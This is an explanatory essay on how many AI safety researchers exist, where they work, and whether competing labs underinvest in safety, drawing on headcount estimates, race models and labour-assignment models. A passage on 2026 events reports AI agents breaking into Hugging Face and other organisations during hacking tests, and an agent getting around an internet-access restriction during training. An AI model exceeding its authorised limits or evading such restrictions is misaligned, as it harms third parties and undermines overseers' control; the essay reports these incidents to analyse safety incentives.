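# How AI safety researchers are distributed among labs and other institutions, and whether too little safety work gets done

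## Who does AI safety research, and where

AI safety research is meant to reduce the harm AI systems may cause, either because people misuse them or because the systems act against their developers' intentions. Much of it is technical. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, train them to behave as intended, and study their internal workings (interpretability). Other people in AI safety write policy, advise governments or campaign. Some people in both groups work at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The rest work for government bodies, non-profit groups, start-ups and universities.

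A technical researcher with a good record may hold offers from several of these employers at once. The offers differ in pay, access to unreleased models, freedom to publish, and what the employer plans to do with the results. Jan Leike, for example, co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI systems controllable, and then joined Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Anthropic began when Dario Amodei left OpenAI with six colleagues after disagreements over AI safety.

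When Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, the total number of safety researchers in the world did not change. Whether there is too little safety work in total is a separate question from whether the people who do it are in the wrong places, and a measure can help with one without affecting the other. A grant that trains a hundred new researchers raises the total even if they all join the same lab, while a pay rise at one lab may only draw people away from another.

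### The terms

Suppose a restaurant on a busy street could hire a pest controller for one more day a week. The extra day would be worth £200 to the restaurant because there would be fewer rats. This is the *private value* of the work, which is what it is worth to the employer and so the most the employer would pay. The shops on either side would get fewer rats too, which is worth another £150 to them, but they would pay nothing. That £150 is the *external benefit*, the value that goes to people outside the deal. If the controller charges £250, the restaurant declines, even though the work would be worth £350 to the street as a whole. Economists call this *underinvestment*, meaning that less work gets done than if the employer also counted the neighbours' benefit.

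The basic argument for thinking that too little safety research gets done treats an AI lab like the restaurant, and other labs and the public like its neighbours. The argument holds only if the external benefit is large and the neighbours can't organise to pay their share, and neither condition is certain.

The remaining terms are about placement. *Sorting* is the way pest controllers end up at particular restaurants, through the offers that restaurants make and the choices that controllers make. One controller takes the best-paid job and another the job nearest home, and nothing guarantees that the result puts them where the rats are. The *marginal* controller is one more added to a given team. A fourth controller in a kitchen that already has three may catch very little, even if the four catch plenty on average, and in the same way a safety team's record is a poor guide to what one more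 researcher would add to it. *Replaceability* is how far someone else would have done the job as well if this person had turned it down. If the next applicant is nearly as good, the controller who takes the job hardly changes the number of rats on the street, however many he personally catches. (The next applicant then goes and does something else, which may matter more.)

### McAleese's count

One detailed public estimate of the size of the AI safety workforce is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025). He uses full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is a year of full-time work, done by one person or shared among several. For 2022, he had estimated about 300 FTEs in technical safety research and 100 in non-technical work. For 2025, he estimated about 600 and 500.

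He searched for organisations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it, partly with Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool from Google, and then visited their websites. He based his number for each organisation on its team page, LinkedIn, its publications and the people associated with it, and he called that number "an intuitive guess". For the big labs he relied on research agendas and publications, and he included only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

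The technical list comes to 629 FTEs, of which 604 were at organisations still active in 2025. Four large AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta) have 90 of those 604, or 15%. The British government has 51, nearly all at the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. University groups have about 130. The remaining 330 or so, more than half of the total, work at non-profit groups, start-ups and training programmes, or on their own. More than half of all the active entries on the list have five people or fewer.

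| Organisation | Type | Technical FTEs, Sept 2025 | Non-technical FTEs, Sept 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier lab | 40 | no entry |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier lab | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | Frontier lab | 15 | 10 |
| Meta | Large AI company | 5 | no entry |
| xAI | Large AI company | no entry | no entry |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | 50 | 25 |
| European AI Office | Government | no entry | 50 |
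| METR (tests what AI systems can do) | Non-profit | 31 | no entry |
| Apart Research | Non-profit | 30 | no entry |
| Goodfire (interpretability) | Start-up | 29 | no entry |
| Apollo Research (tests models for deception) | Evaluation group | 19 | no entry |
| Redwood Research | Non-profit | 10 | no entry |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Non-profit | no entry | 40 |

"No entry" means that the organisation is missing from the list, so its staff count is unknown rather than zero. xAI, for example, trains frontier models but appears on neither list. The figures stop at September 2025. Anthropic's total staff nearly tripled over the following twelve months, so at least its row is probably out of date.

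McAleese's non-technical list needs separate handling because a good part of it is not research. Alongside policy institutes, it includes the European AI Office, which is a regulator, and Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development and is listed with 20 FTEs. Adding the two totals to get "1,100 AI safety researchers" therefore counts officials and campaigners as researchers.

Part of the field's apparent growth comes from recounting. In the headline figures, technical work doubled in three years and non-technical work grew fivefold. McAleese's newer and longer list yields growth of about 21% a year in technical FTEs and roughly 30% in non-technical ones. Projecting back from 2025 at those rates gives about 340 technical and 230 non-technical FTEs in 2022, so the headline figure of 100 non-technical FTEs for that year was probably too low.

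Another error in his model works in the opposite direction, making growth look too slow. The model gives every organisation its present size from the day it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010. A commenter who remembered 2015 put the whole field at 30 people at most that year, and McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high. Correcting this alone would raise the estimated growth rate above 21% a year. Another commenter compared that 21% with growth of perhaps 30 to 40% a year in capability research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful or useful. Capability research may well be growing faster, but these two numbers are too rough to establish it.

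Google Scholar profiles are separate evidence that the growth is real. In 2022, 45 researchers listed AI governance as an interest, and by 2025 more than 300 did. People choose these labels themselves, so some may have relabelled work they were already doing.

### What the count misses

Readers of the post raised several objections, and McAleese accepted most of them. An academic who works on technical safety argued that the total counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses many university researchers who do safety work full-time without using the name or belonging to such a group. The same reader suggested looking for missing entries among Chinese research institutes and American "responsible AI" programmes. Another reader thought dozens of organisations were missing.

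Some entries are too high. McAleese gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge 25 non-technical FTEs, but someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of its work bears on the risks of advanced AI. Apart Research was first listed twice by mistake, with 10 and with 40 FTEs. After a reader asked whether the second row covered hackathon volunteers, the two rows were replaced with a single row of 30. That change is larger than the total FTE count of most organisations on the list.

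The lab figures surprised commenters most. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at 40 or more, against McAleese's 30, and another asked how he had arrived at such small numbers for Anthropic and DeepMind. He replied that he could be underestimating, because both companies had been growing quickly and many of their employees may work on safety part of the time without belonging to a safety team. If the lab figures are undercounted more than the others, the labs' true share of technical safety work is above 15%. Doubling all four lab figures would raise it to about 26%.

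A commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions of past years always go up, as if each new survey found people who had been there all along, and inferred that the true current total is 50 to 100% higher than his count, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. But part of the upward revision comes from the change in the model rather than from newly found people, which weakens the inference. Comparing the new list with the 2022 model may give a better estimate of the error. Extrapolated to 2025, that model predicted 484 technical FTEs, and the new list has 604, or 25% more. However, that gap includes both missed organisations and faster growth than McAleese had expected, and nobody has separated the two.

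Even an exact headcount would not show that too few people work on AI safety, because underinvestment is a claim about costs and benefits, which a headcount does not measure. One commenter compared the count with nearly 700,000 "green jobs" in Britain, but another objected that most of those are not research jobs. McAleese instead chose large technical projects, citing about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project and about 2,000 for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, and concluded that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. He took those estimates from ChatGPT with web search, so they should be treated as rough, and the size of a successful biology project is no evidence of how hard it is to make AI systems safe.

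### Total staff, and the missing ratio

The labs' overall growth is much better documented. Anthropic had a team of about 40 in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, apparently from late 2023, reports that Anthropic grew from 85 people at the start of that year to 300 by the time of writing, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770.

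Anthropic filed a share prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports from the prospectus that the company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, but gives no separate figure for safety staff. Headcount grew by about 170% in the year to 30 September 2026, according to an amended filing described in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Anthropic therefore added some 3,300 people in that year, more than five times the number of technical safety FTEs that McAleese found worldwide. How many of the 3,300 do safety research is unknown.

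Safety researchers' share of Anthropic's staff in September 2025 could be anywhere from 2% to nearly 7%, depending on defensible assumptions about whom to count. Anthropic must have had about 1,960 employees at the end of that month, and McAleese gave it 40 technical safety FTEs, or 2% of all staff. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* (2026), an Anthropic report on its own workforce put technical employees at 56% of the total, down from 61% a year earlier, because sales, finance and recruitment had grown faster. Using the 61% figure, safety researchers were 3.3% of technical staff, or nearly 7% if McAleese missed half of them. None of these percentages is a ratio of safety to capability staff, since the other technical employees include people who build products, run servers and guard the network.

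Automated counting does not solve this problem. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for machine-learning researchers at IT consultancies who could take on safety projects. They scored employees' LinkedIn CVs with keyword filters and language models, then used a statistical model to estimate from the scores how many researchers each firm had. As a check, they also ran the method on well-known AI companies. For Anthropic, which had 2,000 employees at the time, it estimated 9 machine-learning researchers. They call that result implausibly low and explain that they had tuned the model to consultancies, where such researchers are very rare, and that for Anthropic it used only keyword matches, with no language model reading the CVs. Better settings would presumably correct the number, but they would not show which of the researchers work on safety,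 because CVs seldom include that information.

A deeper problem is that much of the work is both safety research and product development. According to Observer, Amodei's earlier research helped advance the use of human feedback in training AI systems. Such training makes a model less likely to do what its developers did not intend, and also makes it a much better product. A hospital supplier that teaches its software to reject a scan of the wrong body part is doing robustness work, which safety researchers also do, though nobody there would call it that. A count by employer can miss that supplier, and a count by team, such as McAleese's count at the labs, can miss an engineer who spends one day a week on safety. Counting by purpose means asking people why they do their work, which may not narrow the count much at a company like Anthropic, whose prospectus gives the responsible development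 of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit as the purpose of the whole firm.

AI tools make it even harder to separate safety staff from capability staff. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, to run experiments, process training data, and automate evaluations and safety audits. An engineer there may direct a capability experiment and a safety audit in the same afternoon, but anyone counting staff has to classify that engineer under one or the other.

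## Whether competing labs pay for enough safety work

A lab faces the same choice as the restaurant with the rats, except that safety work can also delay its product. Suppose a lab could test its next model more thoroughly. The researchers would cost £10 million, and releasing the model a few weeks late would cost another £40 million in lost sales. On average the tests would prevent £200 million of harm, but the lab would have borne only £30 million of it. The lab would spend £50 million to save itself £30 million, so it skips the tests.

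The main drawback of safety work in this example is delay. Much of the economic research on AI safety therefore studies races, in which a firm that slows down may lose the market to a rival that doesn't.

### Models of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out an early version in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build a transformative AI system. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level.

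If the teams know each other's capabilities and a team gets nothing when a rival wins, a leader who is 0.2 ahead can set its safety at 0.2. If it chose 0.3, the runner-up could cut its own safety to just under 0.1 and overtake. A lead of 0.2 therefore means an 80% chance of disaster, and a closer race makes disaster more likely. The risk is lower if the teams are less hostile. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, points out that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster, perhaps because coming first isn't worth much or because a disaster would damage the whole economy. If a rival's safe win were worth half as much to the runner-up as its own, the leader could raise its safety to 0.4.

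Customers, liability law and regulation normally give companies reasons to make their products safe. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that competition to be first could outweigh those reasons, so that every company might prefer that all took more care, while each gained by taking less. They thought companies were more likely to cooperate if they trusted one another and shared both the gains from success and the losses from failure.

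*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds market structure to the analysis. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hits every firm, but it slows the firm down and so reduces its chance of reaching AGI first.

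When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. One way to explain this is to assume, as Armstrong and his colleagues did, that the danger depends on how careful the winner was. A firm's safety spending then matters only if that firm wins, and each new rival makes that less likely.

Above some critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative for the firms themselves, and they race anyway. Suppose three firms are racing, the chance of catastrophe is 30%, and a fourth firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe whether or not it took part. If it stays out, its expected loss is 30. If it joins, the risk rises to 32%, but it gets a one-in-four chance of a prize worth 60 if there is no catastrophe. That chance is worth about 10, so its expected loss falls to about 22.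 It joins, although it would be better off if nobody raced. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this reasoning to its limit, where a catastrophe that hits every player equally cancels out of each player's decision to race. The cancellation is exact only if a firm's own entry adds nothing to the danger. In the example, entry adds two percentage points, too little to keep the firm out.

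More resources for each firm always bring AGI closer in this model, but the effect on doom risk depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources lower the risk because firms can increase both safety and speed. Above it, they raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk when there are few firms and reduce it when there are many. The critical number depends on how large the prize and the danger are, so the number of labs today is not enough to tell whether the industry is above or below it.

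Even the claim that more competitors mean more danger depends on how the race is modelled. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who push an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold, beyond which all of them may perish. Going from one player to two creates the danger, but adding more makes everyone less reckless, plausibly because each player has a smaller chance of winning and so less reason to risk dying. The 2026 model instead lets firms move resources between speed and safety, which makes it a closer match to a lab deciding how many safety researchers to hire.

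These models also explain why the head of a lab might warn about AI while racing to build it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recall in *Racing to Ruin* that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers behind the AGI race model work, firms may also want regulation because a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to cut corners.

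### The prize and the shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for a lab in a race to go too fast. The lab wants to beat its rivals to the prize, and it ignores the part of the danger that falls on others. Only the second is an external cost like the one in the £200 million example.

Gan's model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms human experts in every scientific field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The model fixes the safety share at 5% and lets labs choose the share for capability research. Slower progress gives safety research more time to reduce the danger at each later stage, but dangerous systems also stay in use longer.

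Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. The unit is cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly danger, in which 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace for all labs, a month's delay would cost them only the interest on later profits, or 0.25%, so they would accept any month that cut the total by at least 0.0025. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, if there are three labs. Its threshold is therefore three times as high, at 0.75%. It also loses ground to its rivals by waiting, which adds another 7.5 percentage points. The full threshold is

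*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly interest rate, *κ* how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and *π* the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner. With three labs it comes to about 8.3%, or 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
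|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under one rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These probabilities are calibrated scenarios, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that racing labs would spend exactly 50% on research. Gan acknowledges that the contest for the prize looks dominant partly because of that choice. The order of the calculation also matters, since removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if it is done first, but only 39% if it is done second.

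If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average, and the danger to others that labs don't count accounts for a larger share. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of *κ* reproduces the assumed race. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, but those estimates don't assume a full-speed race, so they should be lower than the model's figure.

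If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, labs would speed up. Going slowly would prevent less harm because labs would have more safety knowledge, while a lead over rivals would be worth just as much. Capability research would rise from 50% to 75% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Gan's equations imply that the chance would be about 46% if capability research stayed at 50%, so the speedup cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction in risk. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share would lower the chance to 4.1%.

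Gan's model does not count customer revenue towards a lab's payoff, so a lab can put 25% into safety and 75% into capability research, leaving nothing for customers. No real lab would stop serving customers altogether. The effect does not depend entirely on this extreme case, because a safety share of 10% also raises capability research, to 58.9%, and leaves room for customers. But a lab that needed revenue would probably speed up less than the model predicts.

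Gan's model assumes a 5% safety share, so it is better evidence about speed than about safety spending. Gan notes that a lab free to choose its share would move computing power into safety from serving customers, which earns nothing in the model. The model therefore cannot show that labs would choose too little safety work, but it does show why extra safety work may achieve less than its advocates expect if labs remain free to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. Even if that knowledge grows almost as fast as the firms can develop the technology, both may still race.

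### How safety can pay

The lab in the opening example skipped the tests because it counted only £30 million of avoided harm. If business customers would pay £25 million more for a thoroughly tested model, the tests would be worth £55 million to the lab and cost £50 million. The lab would then run them for its own benefit, even without regulation or concern for the public. The argument that labs don't underinvest in safety is that such gains are common. Customers prefer products that work as intended, and courts can make a company pay for damage. A scandal can cost the company future sales, and its own systems may be among the first things a badly behaved model harms.

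Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses the role of customers. One company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot cuts their costs, but it sometimes gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. Safety training makes such accidents rarer, but each extra batch of training data helps less than the last.

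The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, and each agency can add its own safety training before they compete for travellers. The provider pays nothing when an accident happens, but it still has a reason to spend on safety, because a safer chatbot is worth more to each agency and the provider gets part of that extra value through the fee.

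The provider trains the model once, and every agency benefits. If ten agencies will each pay a little more for a safer model, the provider has ten times as much to gain as it would from one. More competing agencies can therefore raise the provider's safety spending. For example, if the useful effect of the provider's data grows with the square root of the amount collected, doubling the number of agencies quadruples the data the provider collects, as long as the agencies are still adding their own training. But fiercer rivalry among a fixed number of agencies can reduce the provider's spending, because it leaves the agencies with less profit to share.

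The agencies also have a competitive reason to spend on safety themselves. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. Part of its gain is the others' loss, so the agencies together spend more than would maximise the industry's profits. If there are enough agencies and their services are similar enough, they even spend more than would maximise market welfare, which Tsoy defines as profits plus the value that consumers get from the services. Competition for travellers makes the product safer because safety helps an agency win business, whereas competition for the prize in Gan's race makes labs faster and the world less safe.

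The provider, by contrast, may well spend too little, because it bears the full cost of its safety training but receives only part of the benefit. If it charges a subscription and captures half of the gain in each negotiation, it collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise welfare. This result relies on the same square-root assumption and holds as long as the agencies are still adding training of their own. All the agencies would gain if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but they negotiate one at a time, so none has a reason to pay for training the others would get free.

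Yet the chatbots end up no less safe in that case, because each agency adds training until it reaches the level of safety it wants. The agencies make up for whatever the provider leaves out, so ten agencies each pay for work that the provider could have done once. The provider's shortfall reduces safety only when the agencies add no training of their own. Even then, the provider can do more safety training than the welfare optimum, but by Tsoy's formulas only if it charges a subscription, captures more than half of the gain and has customers that compete fiercely.

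Moving part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider would not change anyone's safety spending, because the provider would raise its fees to match. Adding new liability would make safety more valuable but the business less profitable, and so less worth investing in. The first effect is larger if safety training can prevent most accidents. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out harm to consumers that no company pays for. Including that harm need not raise the ideal level of safety spending, because people use a safer chatbot more, and more use leads to more of the accidents that training can't prevent.

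The prospect of losing its own profits could restrain a lab even without pressure from customers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms profit from advancing a technology, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. While the danger is small, each keeps going whatever the other does. Once it is large enough, each would rather stop if the other does too. If each can see immediately when the other has stopped, both stop without any outside rule before the danger goes far beyond what a single firm would accept.

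That result depends on trust and good information. Racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium if a firm learns only very slowly that its rival has stopped, or if each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops. Even a lab that stops to protect its own profits is ignoring the public's losses. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that count some of those losses find it easier to hold back together, which implies that firms counting only their own profits will sometimes race when pausing would be better for everyone.

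### What happened in 2026

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic presents safety as a reason for business customers to choose its models. That fits Tsoy's account, in which a provider earns more because its customers have fewer accidents. A company selling shares has an incentive to describe its costs as advantages, but it can also be penalized for misleading investors. The claim is therefore decent evidence that some customers care about safety, but weak evidence of how much they would pay for it. Better evidence would come from contracts that a lab won or lost because of its safety record, or from price differences between models that are similar except in safety.

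Unsafe agents also delayed OpenAI's own training in the same year. In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The evaluation group METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August.

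After its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

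These events count against the simplest race models, in which a lab that pauses alone only helps its rivals win. OpenAI paused while competitors kept releasing models. Research that would have kept its agents under control would clearly have been valuable to OpenAI itself, because it would have saved weeks of training and perhaps a product launch. A lab planning its 2027 budget can now estimate the value of such research much better.

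But the pauses came after the incidents, so they are poor evidence that the labs had spent enough on safety beforehand. Hugging Face also bore part of the damage without having agreed to take part in anyone's test, so some of the harm fell outside the lab. We also can't infer much from pauses of a few weeks about the long delays in Gan's scenario, where a common rule would add 51 months. A lab may accept a short pause to fix a fault and still refuse to slow down for years. In Gan's model, when one of three labs adopts the slow pace alone, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35%, and the total risk reduction is 27% of what a rule for all three would bring.

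Fear of regulation may also have influenced the labs, but nobody has separated its effect from that of commercial motives. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and outside audits. It contains no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan therefore expects it to reduce risk somewhat if the audits lead to more safety work, but not to slow the race.

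### Harms that customers can and cannot see

Much of the disagreement between the two cases arises because they cover different harms. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophes, and Gan leaves out the customers who might pay for safety. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad advice soon gets complaints from travellers, and it can test two models side by side and pay more for the better one. For harms like this, the market has a real chance of producing close to the right amount of safety work, and competition may even produce more than that.

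Labs have less incentive to prevent harm to people who are not their customers. Someone who loses money to a fraudster using an AI model may never learn which model it was, and the fraudster is unlikely to demand a safer one. The lab has a private reason to prevent the fraud only if a court, a regulator or a journalist traces the harm back to it. The incentive is weaker still when the harm is spread widely, because if a million people each lose a small amount, it may not be worthwhile for any of them to sue.

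Even a well-informed customer has little reason to pay for safety work that prevents catastrophes. Suppose a bank pays extra to use the most careful lab's model. If another lab's system causes a disaster, the bank suffers as much as a competitor that bought the cheapest model. The bank's payment may slightly reduce the danger for everyone, but almost all of that benefit goes to others, so customers face the same problem as the labs. In the opening example, most of the £25 million that made the tests worthwhile would disappear.

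Liability also deters less as the harm grows, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and after a large enough disaster there might be no court to order it to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that falling behind competitors is a more pressing threat to many AI firms' survival than liability for a catastrophe, which is rare and uncertain. It cites OpenAI's closure of its superalignment team as evidence that labs are putting the problem off. That team worked on the risks that customers have least reason to pay for, though its closure does not show how much safety work the company did in total, since members can move to other teams.

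The argument that labs underinvest is therefore strongest for research that addresses catastrophic risks but does little for current products, such as work on whether a much more capable future model could deceive the people testing it. A lab may still pay for such work because its founders care about the risk or because it helps to recruit staff, but these motives may not lead it to spend as much as the public benefit justifies. Labs have a stronger commercial reason to fund research on keeping today's agents within their instructions, because customers want it and the events of 2026 made it expensive to go without.

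As AI improves, some work on future risks gains commercial value. A few years ago, an AI system breaking out of a test and attacking another company was a hypothetical in papers on future risks. Now labs lose training time to such incidents, so they have a commercial reason to prevent them. If the same methods also work on more capable systems, labs will fund part of the defence against catastrophe out of self-interest. But if the methods only prevent the kinds of failure that have already happened, more spending on them could do little to reduce the larger danger. It could even encourage labs to take more risk, as the faster race in Gan's model suggests.

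## How a labour market assigns safety researchers, and when it assigns them badly

Economists use assignment models to predict who ends up in which job when employers compete on pay. No published model appears to assign AI safety researchers to labs, and the closest ones, such as Gan's race model, allocate computing power instead. But the basic theory needs only arithmetic, and economists have applied more elaborate versions to industrial scientists and to talented people choosing a profession.

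### One researcher and two labs

Suppose a safety researcher has offers from two labs. Her work at each lab would have a private value to that lab, *v*. She may also value working there for reasons other than pay, *a*, perhaps because she believes in the lab's mission or likes her colleagues. Her work would also have an external benefit, *e*, to everyone else, such as people who would otherwise appear in AI-made sexual images without their consent, an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

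In this invented example, all amounts are in millions of dollars a year. Lab A is careful, with *v* = 1.2, *a* = 0.3 and *e* = 1.0. Lab B is less careful, with *v* = 1.0, *a* = 0 and *e* = 3.0. Its *e* is higher because more danger remains there for the researcher to reduce.

Lab B can offer her at most 1.0. Working at lab A is itself worth 0.3 to her, so she would accept any wage above 0.7 there, and lab A would pay up to 1.2. She therefore goes to A for a wage between 0.7 and 1.2, depending on how well each side bargains. With free bargaining over pay, she goes wherever *v* + *a* is largest, and that sum is 1.5 at A and 1.0 at B.

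The wage reconciles what the lab wants with what she wants. If she disliked lab A, it could pay her more to make up for that, as long as her work was valuable enough. But benefits to people outside the bargain don't affect the wage. A planner who counted everyone's benefit would send her where *v* + *a* + *e* is largest, which is B, for a total of 4.0 instead of 2.5.

Outsiders would gain 2.0 more if she went to B, and a payment of just over 0.5 would persuade her to go. They could pool their money to pay her and still come out ahead, but in practice each would rather let the others pay. A government or foundation could instead pay either the researcher or the lab. With a grant of 0.6 for hiring her, lab B could offer 1.6 and outbid A.

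Now suppose the two values of *e* are swapped, so that her work has an external benefit of 3.0 at A and 1.0 at B. The planner's totals become 4.5 and 2.0, so she should go to A, which is where bargaining sends her even though the wage still doesn't reflect *e*. Bargaining puts her in the wrong lab only if *e* is higher at B by more than 0.5, the amount by which *v* + *a* is lower there. So we can't judge sorting from the size of the external benefit without knowing how it differs between labs. The benefit could be higher or lower at a careless lab, which has more harm to prevent but may ignore what its safety researchers find.

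### A better-paid job outside safety

If she also has an offer to do capability research, with *v* = 2.0 and no workplace or external benefit, she takes it.

| Job | *v* | *a* | *e* | What decides her choice (*v* + *a*) | What the planner counts (*v* + *a* + *e*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety at lab A | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Safety at lab B | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Capability research | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

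A subsidy of 0.6 for any safety job raises A to 2.1 and B to 1.6, so she returns to safety research, but at A. A larger uniform subsidy would not send her to B either, because A would stay 0.5 ahead. A subsidy for B alone has to exceed 1.0 to beat the capability job. If A already gets 0.6, B needs more than 1.1 in total, so the broad subsidy makes it more expensive to move her to B.

The uniform subsidy also goes to people who would have done safety research without it. If ten researchers receive 0.6 each and only one of them would otherwise have taken the capability job, the funder spends 6.0 to raise the planner's total by 0.5. The planner counts the subsidy as a transfer to the researchers and their labs, not as a loss, but a foundation with a fixed budget could have spent the money on something else.

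On the other hand, a funder needs to know much less to run a uniform subsidy. Suppose *e* is really 3.0 at A and 1.0 at B, but the funder believes the reverse and pays her 1.1 to work at B. The planner's total is then 2.0, the same as for the capability job, so the payment has achieved nothing. With the uniform subsidy of 0.6, she would have gone to A, for a total of 4.5.

These results also assume that capability research has no external benefit or harm. If the capability job sped up a dangerous race and did 1.0 of harm to outsiders, its total value would be 1.0, and bringing her back to lab A would be worth 1.5 instead of 0.5. If the job instead helped cure diseases, moving her could be a mistake.

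A race can also reduce *e*, because the labs in Gan's model speed up when safety work improves. This speed-up cancels 26–34% of the gain from more productive safety effort. If 30% of the external benefit disappeared at both labs, B would still be the better place for her, but by 0.9 instead of 1.5.

### Canidio's model of researchers and labs

With many researchers and many labs, anyone who moves leaves a vacancy for someone else to fill, so a planner has to compare whole arrangements. Canidio, in *The Allocation of Scientific Talent*, does this for firms that hire scientists. In his model, *a* is a researcher's ability rather than a workplace benefit, and *L* is the size of the lab, including its machines and technicians. Each firm hires one researcher and produces an amount of knowledge

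*k* = *a* *f*(*L*),

where *f* rises with the size of the lab. Ability and size multiply each other, so total knowledge is greatest when the best researcher works in the largest lab, the second best in the second largest, and so on.

Each firm's return, *φ*(*k*, *V*), depends on its own knowledge, *k*, and on the stock of public knowledge, *V*. This stock is the sum of what all firms produce, multiplied by the strength of the spillovers, *ν*. Each firm is too small to affect *V* noticeably, so when it bids for researchers it ignores its own contribution to *V*, which is the external benefit in this model.

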